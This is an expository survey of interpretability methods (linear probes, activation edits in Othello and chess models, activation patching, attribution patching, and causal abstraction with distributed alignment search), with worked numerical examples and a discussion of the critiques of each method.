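If researchers edit every layer, they can't tell at which layer the network uses the board, so Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu edited one layer at a time in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). They trained a linear probe L to decode the board from an activation, and a second map to convert a board back into an activation. They could then replace an activation z with a new one, z′, such that L(z′) = s′, where s′ is the board they wanted.

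They chose two possible next moves from the same position, played the second, and edited the activation to encode the board the first would have produced. If the network uses the edited board, its logits should resemble those it produces when the first move is played. Over 50 games, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game.

Edits at the last two layers did not appear to affect the choice of move, even though linear probes decode the board there with about 99.5% accuracy, so the board remains readable after the network has finished using it. Because the effect of edits fades late in the game, Hazineh and colleagues suggested that Othello-GPT then relies on surface statistics. Nanda and colleagues' results count against a complete switch, because editing every layer in positions after move 30 still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

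Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could decode much of the board from its activations. Editing the decoded board did not change this network's moves as expected, but the same edits worked in a network with four layers and one head. The one-layer result is a clear case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. However, the edit had little chance of working, because the activation after the only layer goes straight to the final scoring step, leaving no attention head or MLP to work out moves from the new board.

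### A chess model trained on human games

The Othello edits worked on the network trained on random games, but similar edits worked poorly on the one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the human dataset was too small. He turned to chess and trained on 16 million Lichess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello archives.

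His networks have 8 or 16 layers and read a game as text, one character at a time. Like Othello-GPT, they start with no information about the rules. They made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. In a random sample of 100 games they played, every game had diverged from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn.

Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of 13 states (empty, or one of six kinds of piece for each player). Their best accuracy was 99.1% on the 8-layer network and 99.6% on the 16-layer one, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the smaller network and layer 12 in the larger one.

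For each edit, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, such as "my pawn on C2", while leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
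| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 layers | No | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Yes | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | No | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Yes | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from about 41% to over 90% is weak evidence that the edit changed the board state the network uses. Karvonen deliberately removed the piece that the network was about to move, so an edit that only stopped it from choosing that piece would fix most of the errors. Checking the same moves against the original board gives better evidence. In the 16-layer network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board, but only 85.4% were legal on the original. At least 6.6% of its moves, and at least 8.6% of the 8-layer network's, must therefore have been legal only on the altered board. One example is a queen moving to the square where the removed pawn had stood, which requires the network to treat that square as empty.

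Editing a single layer of the 8-layer network produces the same pattern as in Hazineh and colleagues' Othello results. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

With no edit, the figure is 41.0%. An edit at the last layer therefore has almost no effect, and an edit at either of the first two layers gives a worse result than no edit.

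#### Editing the player's skill

Player strength, measured by Elo rating, is another hidden property of human games that helps predict the next move. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 88.6% accuracy on the 8-layer network and 90.5% on the 16-layer one, compared with about 70% on untrained networks.

To edit skill, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players. He then added or subtracted this difference while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table gives the network's score, with a draw counting as half a win.

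| Network | Start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 layers | Standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers | Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The gain after random moves may be large because the network learned to predict the moves of the particular players in a game, and players who move randomly look weak. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill direction would then make the network predict the moves of stronger players, which it could already do. The direction may also reflect other differences between games by strong and weak players, such as the positions that good players tend to reach, so it is harder to interpret than the direction for a pawn on C2.

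### Directions for reading and for writing

Karvonen could take a direction for skill from a probe's weights or from a difference between averages, and the two need not agree. A probe finds the best direction for reading a property, which can differ from the direction along which the network writes it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). They call the reading weights a "filter" and the trace a signal leaves in the measurements a "pattern".

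A made-up activation with two numbers shows the difference. Let s be the owner of D4, with +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let n be some unrelated quantity. Suppose the network writes s along (1, 0) and n along (1, 1):

x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1) = (s + n, n)

The first number mixes s and n. Subtracting the second number from it leaves exactly s, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). The second number contains nothing about D4, and the probe uses it only to cancel n. The probe's direction is 45 degrees away from the one the network writes along.

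Suppose D4 is "yours" and n is 3, so the activation is (2, 3). Either of two additions to it will change the probe's output to "mine".

| Edit | New activation | Owner (first number minus second) | n (second number) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 3) | −1 | 3 |
| Add the reading direction, (1, −1) | (3, 2) | +1 | 2 |
| Add the writing direction, (2, 0) | (4, 3) | +1 | 3 |

The first edit changes n as well as the owner. If n stood for another square, the edit would have damaged the network's information about that square. Karvonen saw something similar when he deleted the pawn on C2 and the other pawns became less distinct in the decoded board. The mismatch between reading and writing could be the cause, but he did not test this.

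The standard correction multiplies the reading weights by the covariance of the activations, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does for brain recordings:

a = Σₓ w / var(s)

Σₓ records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, if s and n are uncorrelated and var(s) is 1, the formula turns w = (1, −1) back into (1, 0). If the probe is a least-squares fit to a property with two values, this corrected vector points in the same direction as an average difference like Karvonen's.

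Even the corrected direction includes some of n if s and n tend to rise together in the data. Neighbouring discs in Othello often have the same owner, so the average difference for D4 would probably change its neighbours a little too. The chess results don't show which direction is better in practice. The average difference raised skill more than the probe's direction did (31.3% against 24.7% for the 8-layer network, and 43.2% against 42.2% for the larger one), but the probe's direction lowered it more.

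### Editing one game with another game's probe

Probe directions can also show whether a network uses the same internal board for different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on several variants of the game, some on a single variant and others on an equal mixture of two.

| Game | Which moves are legal | What happens to outflanked discs |
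| --- | --- | --- |
| Classic | Moves that outflank an opposing disc | All of them flip |
| NoMidFlip | As in Classic | Only the two at the ends of the line flip |
| DelFlank | Moves next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board |
| Iago | As in Classic | As in Classic, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled |

DelFlank also begins with the discs spread out instead of in the centre. The games differ in how many moves are usually legal, so Chawla and colleagues scored predictions on a common scale:

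score = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the ideal prediction, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every move the same probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the extra prediction loss compared with P. The score is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for a uniform guess. Every network averaged at least 0.98 on the games it had learned.

Chawla and colleagues then trained a separate linear probe for each game on the mixed networks. Editing the board in one game with directions from the other game's probe worked nearly as well as using that game's own probe. They conclude that the games share one representation of the board.

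The success is unsurprising for Classic and NoMidFlip because the two probes' directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. The result for DelFlank is more interesting because its similarity with Classic was only about 0.67. A vector with that similarity still moves an activation two thirds as far along the right direction as a matching vector of equal length. Chawla and colleagues used a strength of 5 at all eight layers and acknowledge that this may be more than the edit needs. An edit that strong could make up for the mismatch, so successful edits alone don't show that the two directions are interchangeable.

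#### Scrambled vocabularies

In the network trained on Classic and Iago, the two sets of directions had a similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. Chawla and colleagues then looked for the rotation of the 512-dimensional space that would bring one set closest to the other. Rotation preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. The best rotation at each layer raised the similarity to 0.98.

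The 0.98 figure needs a baseline, because a rotation in so many dimensions can bring even unrelated sets of directions fairly close together. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same procedure. The gap is evidence of shared structure, but the same directions were used to fit the rotation and to measure the result.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Chawla and colleagues fitted one rotation to paired activations from all layers, then gave the network new Classic games and rotated its activations partway through. Rotating at any of the first seven layers made the network predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than guessing. Evidently, the later layers could continue the computation in the other vocabulary. Rotating after layer 8 worked at first but did worse as the game went on, as expected when no layers remain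 to process the result.

#### Choosing between the rules

Many move sequences are legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards. The best prediction then weights the legal moves of each game by how likely that game is. Probes for which game was being played did no better than a simple baseline in layers 1 to 4, but were about 90% accurate from layer 5 on.

Adding the difference between the two game-identity directions at layer 5 shifted the network towards NoMidFlip moves. The same edit had little effect at other layers, and at layer 5 it barely changed the decoded board. It therefore seems to change which rules the network applies while largely preserving its representation of the discs.

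Chawla and colleagues traced the model's choice between Classic and NoMidFlip to the layer 4 MLP, one attention head in layer 5, and the layer 5 MLP. The layer 4 MLP's output mainly concerns squares on which the two games disagree. The researchers tested this path on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Steering the path towards Classic raised Classic's share of the probability on those moves from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it towards NoMidFlip lowered the share to 0.01. The same kind of edit on the next most important head in layer 5 left the share unchanged, so it is unlikely that just any strong edit would have had this effect.

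DelFlank gave a different result. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19,500 would still be legal in Classic at move 5, and about 19 at move 10, so a network gains almost nothing from representing both boards. On move lists that are legal in both games, a probe at layer 5 decoded the Classic board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering at layer 5 had no effect, but steering at layer 2 pushed the network strongly towards DelFlank moves early in the game and raised the accuracy of the decoded DelFlank board to 77%. The network seems to settle on one game early and then largely stop representing the other game's board.

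These results come from one network size, and Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once. The locations of the layers and heads could differ in another training run.

### What a successful edit leaves open

The edits to Othello-GPT show that information along the probe's directions can control the model's moves in the detail the rules require. They don't show that a difference of the natural size would have the same effect, because researchers choose the strength of the edit. Karvonen tried different strengths for each move until one gave legal moves. This raised the success rate to about 98%, which he presents as an upper bound. Choosing the strength by looking at the answer makes the test easier. A more principled method, setting the strength to bring the probe's score to a fixed value, did 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using the same strength everywhere. The main chess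 result therefore doesn't depend on tuning the strength for each move.

Editing all layers also overrides the network's own corrections. It can show that the board representation matters somewhere in the network, but the single-layer experiments are better evidence of where.

#### Did the edit change only its target?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose checking an edit before running the rest of the network. They train new probes, called validation probes, on separate data and use them to measure the target property and a property that should stay the same:

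completeness = 1 − δ(target after the edit, intended value)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other property after, other property before) / m

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Here δ is the distance between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest change possible, so each score runs from 0 to 1. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, and therefore low reliability. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure for control tasks.)

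Canby and colleagues tested the idea on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy", so they edited whether the subject was singular or plural and checked whether "keys" stayed plural. Every method they tried traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Gradient edits with nonlinear probes did better in early and middle layers, while linear edits did better in later ones. Changing a property's value was more reliable than removing the property. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to the newer models Llama 3 and Pythia and reports higher reliability for a new editing method on most of its grammatical tests.

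In Othello, the same check would be whether an edit to D4 leaves the other 63 squares unchanged. Li and colleagues added a penalty for changes to those squares. Errors were 0.22 per position without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, with no clear trend. Protecting the other squares this way did not consistently improve the moves.

#### Activations that never occur naturally

An edited activation can give the intended reading on every probe and still be unlike any that the network computes on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports such mismatches for three common methods in language models, one of which adds an average difference to the activation. Some mismatches are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate parts of the network that were previously inactive.

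They give an example with a tiny network that has three units and chooses class A when the units' total is above zero. It receives four numbers, and each class contains two possible inputs:

A: (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0)

B: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1)

The average of A minus the average of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to either B input makes the network choose A, so the edit appears to have worked both times.

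| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first edited input leads to A only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal route to A. Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same edited input leads to A in some contexts and, in others, to a third class that no natural input produces there.

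Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones and testing each edit in a range of contexts. They also added a penalty that keeps edited activations close to the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. The penalty lowers the risk that an edit activates a normally silent route, but can't rule it out.

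Across thousands of varied positions, the Othello edits add and remove the moves that the rules require. Edits that worked by accident would be unlikely to do this so consistently. It is still unclear whether the network normally computes those moves in the same way. For reachable boards, researchers could check whether the edited activations are unnatural by comparing them with activations from real games that lead to the altered board. No real game leads to an unreachable board, so this is hardest to check in the cases that best rule out recall.

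## Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers edited Othello-GPT's board by calculating a new activation and choosing how strongly to apply it. Activation patching skips both steps by copying an activation that the network computed on another input. It also doesn't need a probe, so researchers can use it on parts of a network before they know what those parts encode.

The method works best with two inputs that differ in one fact about the hidden state. These two short games are an example:

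- E3, D3, C5, F3
- E3, F3, C5, D3

White plays the same two squares in the opposite order. Both games fill the same eight squares and leave Black to move. The boards differ only at E4, which is black after the first game and white after the second. Black can play C2 only after the first game, because that traps the white disc on D3 between C2 and E4. Black can play F4 only after the second, because that traps the white disc on E4 between F4 and D4. Black's other legal moves are the same in both.

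Researchers call one input "clean" and the other "corrupted". With the first game as the clean input, a patching experiment has five steps:

1. Run the clean game and save the network's activations.
2. Run the corrupted game and record the logits.
3. Run the corrupted game again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, for example the residual stream at the last move after layer 4.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and score the output.
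5. Repeat for other layers, positions or components.

The usual score starts from the difference d between two logits, here C2's minus F4's:

score = (d patched − d corrupted) / (d clean − d corrupted)

Suppose d is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half the effect. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change d, and a score of 1 means it returned d to its clean value.

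A high score shows that the copied activation contains something that differs between the two games and affects the output. This may not be the colour of E4, because the games also differ in which square White played last. Copying the whole stream after layer 8 always scores 1, because the final scoring step uses nothing else. The pattern across layers and positions is therefore more informative than any single high score. A natural activation can also end up in an unnatural combination. For example, copying the whole stream before layer 1 gives the network the impossible game "E3, F3, C5, F3".

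### Restoring a run and damaging one

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it.

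The results differ when a component C depends on two others, A and B.

| What C needs | Restore A alone | Damage A alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both A and B | No effect | C fails |
| Either A or B | C recovers | No effect |

Othello has both cases. C2 is legal after the first game only if D3 is white and E4 is black, so restoring one of these facts has no effect while the other is still wrong. After "E3, D3", Black can play C5 by trapping either D5 or D4, so damaging the network's information about only one of those discs should leave C5 among its predicted moves.

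A patch that doesn't change the output is hard to interpret. The relevant information may be elsewhere, the patch may have restored only one of two things the network needed, or a second route may have made up for the damage. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives only the first explanation.

Restoring a single activation can bring back a prediction that also depends on earlier components, because the saved activation already reflects everything the network computed before it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the prediction, but damaging the components one at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both word vectors are necessary.

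#### Self-repair

Some networks compensate for damage while they run. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If researchers remove one of these heads, a backup head that normally contributes little partly replaces it.

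Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this Hydra effect in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6, so the test would make the head's contribution look less than a third of its normal size.

Path patching can separate the two effects. It changes the input to only one later component and leaves all other connections unchanged. If researchers damage only the direct path from the name mover to the final scoring step, the backup heads receive their normal inputs and do not compensate. The measured drop should then be the full 2.

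### Choices that change the answer

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated several published experiments with different settings and often found different components.

Researchers can corrupt the input in more than one way. For a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they can replace the landmark with the Colosseum or add random noise to the vectors for its words. Earlier work with noise had located factual recall in the early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak in the effect of patching around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they replaced the landmark. Across settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

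They suspect that noise disrupts more than the fact in question. On clean prompts of the Mary and John type, the name movers gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names reversed their roles but kept this attention pattern. Noise split the attention between the right name (0.26) and the wrong one (0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers fully recovered the right name's advantage after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. The Othello pair above avoids this problem because both inputs are legal games.

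The choice of score also matters because probabilities can hide components that work against the right answer. After one kind of corruption, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one known harmful head lowered it by 0.022, which fell short of Zhang and Nanda's detection threshold of 0.027, but they detected the head using the logit difference.

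Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference also has a weakness. A corrupted network usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely breaks the network can look helpful. In the Othello example, a patch that made the two moves equally likely would raise d from −2 to 0 and score 0.33 without restoring any information about E4. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this.

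Researchers also have to decide how much to patch at once. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching several neighbouring MLP layers at once with the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high when they patched groups of three, five and ten layers, respectively. A peak from a group of layers therefore doesn't show that the middle layer is responsible for the effect.

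A patch can only trace the difference between its two inputs, so even the choice of which word to change affects the result. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three known name movers when they changed the second "John", but found all three with almost every method when they changed the first two names instead.

### Estimating patches with gradients

Testing each of Othello-GPT's 64 attention heads at 40 positions takes 2,560 patched runs for one pair of games. Larger models need far more, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest fast approximations such as attribution patching. This replaces each patched run with an estimate from the gradient:

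change in d ≈ (a clean − a corrupted) · ∂d/∂a

Here a is the activation to patch, and ∂d/∂a measures how d responds to a small change in each entry of a during the corrupted run. One backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the network, so the whole sweep takes two forward runs and one backward pass.

The estimate treats the rest of the network as linear, which is exact only if d changes at a constant rate between the two activations. Suppose that a later neuron outputs the larger of a and zero, and that this output adds directly to d. If a is −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one, patching raises d by 2. The gradient at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no change. The gradient at 2 is one, so an estimate from the clean run gives a change of 3, which is too large.

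Attention can produce larger errors in the gradient estimate. For example, a head that chooses between two positions gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between their attention scores. When s is 6, the weight is 0.998 and barely responds to small changes in s. If a patch changes s to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03.

Running real patches on the highest-scoring components removes false positives, but it doesn't recover components that the gradient estimate missed. Averaging the gradient over several points between the two activations makes such misses less likely but takes more runs.

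### Telling two algorithms apart

Patching is most useful when researchers know in advance what pattern each possible mechanism would produce. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out such patterns for networks that track objects as they change places.

Each input is a list of actions, and each action rearranges three or five objects. The network must give the arrangement after every action. Many other tracking problems, including the simulation of simple machines, reduce to the version with five objects. The researchers generated a million lists of 100 actions for each version and mostly used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks learned directly from the correct states. The study therefore examines how a network computes a state, not whether a representation of the state emerges from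 predicting text.

Li, Guo and Andreas considered four algorithms:

- The **sequential** algorithm applies one more action at each layer.
- The **parallel** algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is. This is possible in theory for three objects, but five objects need more layers as the list grows.
- The **associative** algorithm combines neighbouring actions into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on.
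- The **parity-associative** algorithm first works out whether the final arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps from the start. It then finds the remaining information by combining neighbours.

To test them, the researchers corrupted a run by changing only the first action in the list. They then copied into it all the clean activations at one layer, from the first position up to some later position. How many positions they must copy depends on how far the effect of the first action has spread.

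With eight actions, the associative algorithm has the combined effect of actions 1 and 2 at position 2 after one layer. After two layers, position 4 holds the combined effect of actions 1 to 4, and after three layers, position 8 holds the answer. The table shows how many positions a patch must cover to restore the answer, assuming the parallel algorithm needs one layer.

| Patch after layer | Sequential | Parallel | Associative |
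| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity, the parity-associative algorithm should produce a pattern like the associative algorithm's. If they have opposite parity, patches after the parity layers should restore everything about the clean answer except its parity, unless they include the last position.

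Some of the trained networks matched the associative pattern and others matched the parity-associative one. In the second group, patches in the middle region produced predictions with the wrong parity, as expected, and the networks computed parity at around layers 3 to 5. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms. The sequential algorithm can't work for long lists, because a network with 12 layers can't apply 100 actions one layer at a time.

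Linear probes also separated the two groups of networks. The accuracy of probes for the full state rose roughly exponentially with depth in both groups. Probes for parity succeeded in the early layers of the parity-associative networks, but only at the last layer or not at all in the associative networks. Probing and activation patching always sorted the networks in the same way.

This agreement is stronger evidence than either method alone. A half-restored answer could have many causes, but the results together show what information was missing and what role it plays in the prediction.

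Attention patterns fit the same division. In a parity-associative network for three objects, one head attended significantly more to odd actions at about 90% of the list lengths tested. In associative networks, no head did so at more than about 3% of lengths. Associative networks also generalised better to longer lists. Parity-associative networks often still gave the right parity at lengths where they no longer gave the right state.

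The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative one if they had already trained on text, and the parity-associative one if they had not. Li, Guo and Andreas could also influence which algorithm a network learned by changing what it trained on first. Networks that first learned to predict parity usually learned the parity-associative algorithm, and those first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics always learned the associative one. Training first on random sequences made no difference.

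The intermediate layers matter most in the search for world models. In the associative algorithm, they hold the combined effect of the last few actions, which need not match any arrangement the objects were ever in. A probe for the current state can therefore fail at an intermediate layer even when the network is computing that state correctly. Li, Guo and Andreas add that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, so the real mechanisms could be more complicated.

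### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks, tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm, one variable at a time. Researchers write down the algorithm, choose a variable, and identify the part of the network that should store it. They then swap the variable's value between runs on two inputs, in both the algorithm and the network, and compare the outputs.

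One test task gives a network two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes L (whether the left pair matches) and R (whether the right pair matches), then checks whether L equals R.

| Input | L | R | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base: A A B C | yes | no | no |
| Source: A B C C | no | yes | no |
| Base, with L from the source | no | no | yes |

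If an activation stores L, copying it from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to "yes". The test is demanding because neither input gives "yes" by itself, so copying the source's whole answer would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

In Othello, the variable could be the owner of E4 and the algorithm could be the rules for legal moves. It is hard to find the part of the activation that stores the variable. Copying a whole residual stream would also copy information about the other 63 squares, while copying a few neurons relies on each variable having its own neurons.

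Distributed alignment search learns which part to copy. It freezes the network, chooses a layer, and starts with a random rotation R of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, replaces the first k numbers of the base activation with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

h′ = R⁻¹(first k numbers of R h source, remaining numbers of R h base)

The rest of the network then runs on h′. The method compares the output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch. Researchers check the final rotation on pairs that it has not seen. If k is 1, the method amounts to learning a single direction v of length 1:

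h′ = h base + (v · h source − v · h base) v

Unlike the edits with probe directions, this swap doesn't require choosing a strength, because the source input sets the size of the change. But the search can pick a direction that produces the right output even if the network doesn't normally use it for the variable.

### A direction that the network does not use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. The network takes a number x, sets the units to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 × h2 + h3, which equals x. The first unit has no path to the output, the second is always zero, and only the third carries x to the output.

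Suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The table gives the result of patching along different directions.

| Direction | Hidden units | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First two units, (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0) switches the output to the source's value without changing the third unit. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, but because the direction combines the first two units, the patch also adds half of that difference to the second. The second unit's weight of 2 turns that half into the full change in output. As in Grant and colleagues' example, the patch produces the right output through a route that is normally silent.

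Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction representing the order of the two names. They searched separately in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task, and in the residual stream after layer 8, between the heads that write this information and the name mover heads that read it.

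The next table shows the effect of copying each part. A 100% reduction in the logit difference would make the two names equally likely on average.

| What they copied | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
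| Learned direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but copying the whole MLP activation did not produce the intended effect. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

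An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space therefore have no effect on its output, so a search has many disconnected directions to combine with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every component's contribution at that position passes through it, and checking any result against other evidence.

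#### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how a network distributes information, and that even a direction everyone accepts can fail the test for disconnected parts.

Their example is the third unit of the same small network. Raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so even the direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part. Removing that part and patching along what is left raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

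The same calculation for (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, so the supposedly illusory direction does better on the test than the faithful one. If researchers rescale the remaining part to length 1 before patching, both directions give the full output of 5, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the faithful direction look worse. The small network therefore doesn't support the test, with or without rescaling.

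Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction depends on how one describes the hidden units. After a suitable rotation, the direction (1, 1, 0) takes the role of the third unit. But they argue that attention heads and MLP layers in real networks have recognisably different functions, so researchers shouldn't mix their activations freely.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% right. They would count this as a failure to find any structure, since their own studies often reach much higher accuracy, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues think it is significant for one component to shift the logit difference by almost half, because several such components could together change the answer.

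The objection about accuracy is fair for the names task, but it doesn't explain the results on factual recall. There, patches along learned directions in MLP layers did change answers, for example from Paris to Rome. The effect again disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. A successful swap along one of these directions is therefore poor evidence that the layer normally supplies the fact.

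### When the map can be any function

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may replace the rotation with any reversible function.

If different inputs give different activations, and the rest of the network can produce every possible output from some activation, then a powerful enough φ can identify the input, compute L and R itself, and store them in separate places, even if the network never computed either. After a swap, the inverse function only has to return an activation that leads to the required answer.

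This is a new form of the problem with powerful probes. Intervening doesn't remove it, because the map can do the computing both before and after the swap. Tiago Pimentel, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier argued for using the most powerful probes available.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in practice. With nonlinear maps, they reached over 80% interchange accuracy on the matching-pairs task in networks with random weights. On the Mary and John task, language models with random weights reached 100%. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't solve the task. In the original matching-pairs experiments, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

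The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of permitted operations as part of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do so when they learn to repeat sequences. Othello-GPT also seemed to represent the board nonlinearly until Nanda and colleagues labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The lack of examples only modestly supports the restriction, because researchers have mostly searched with linear tools.

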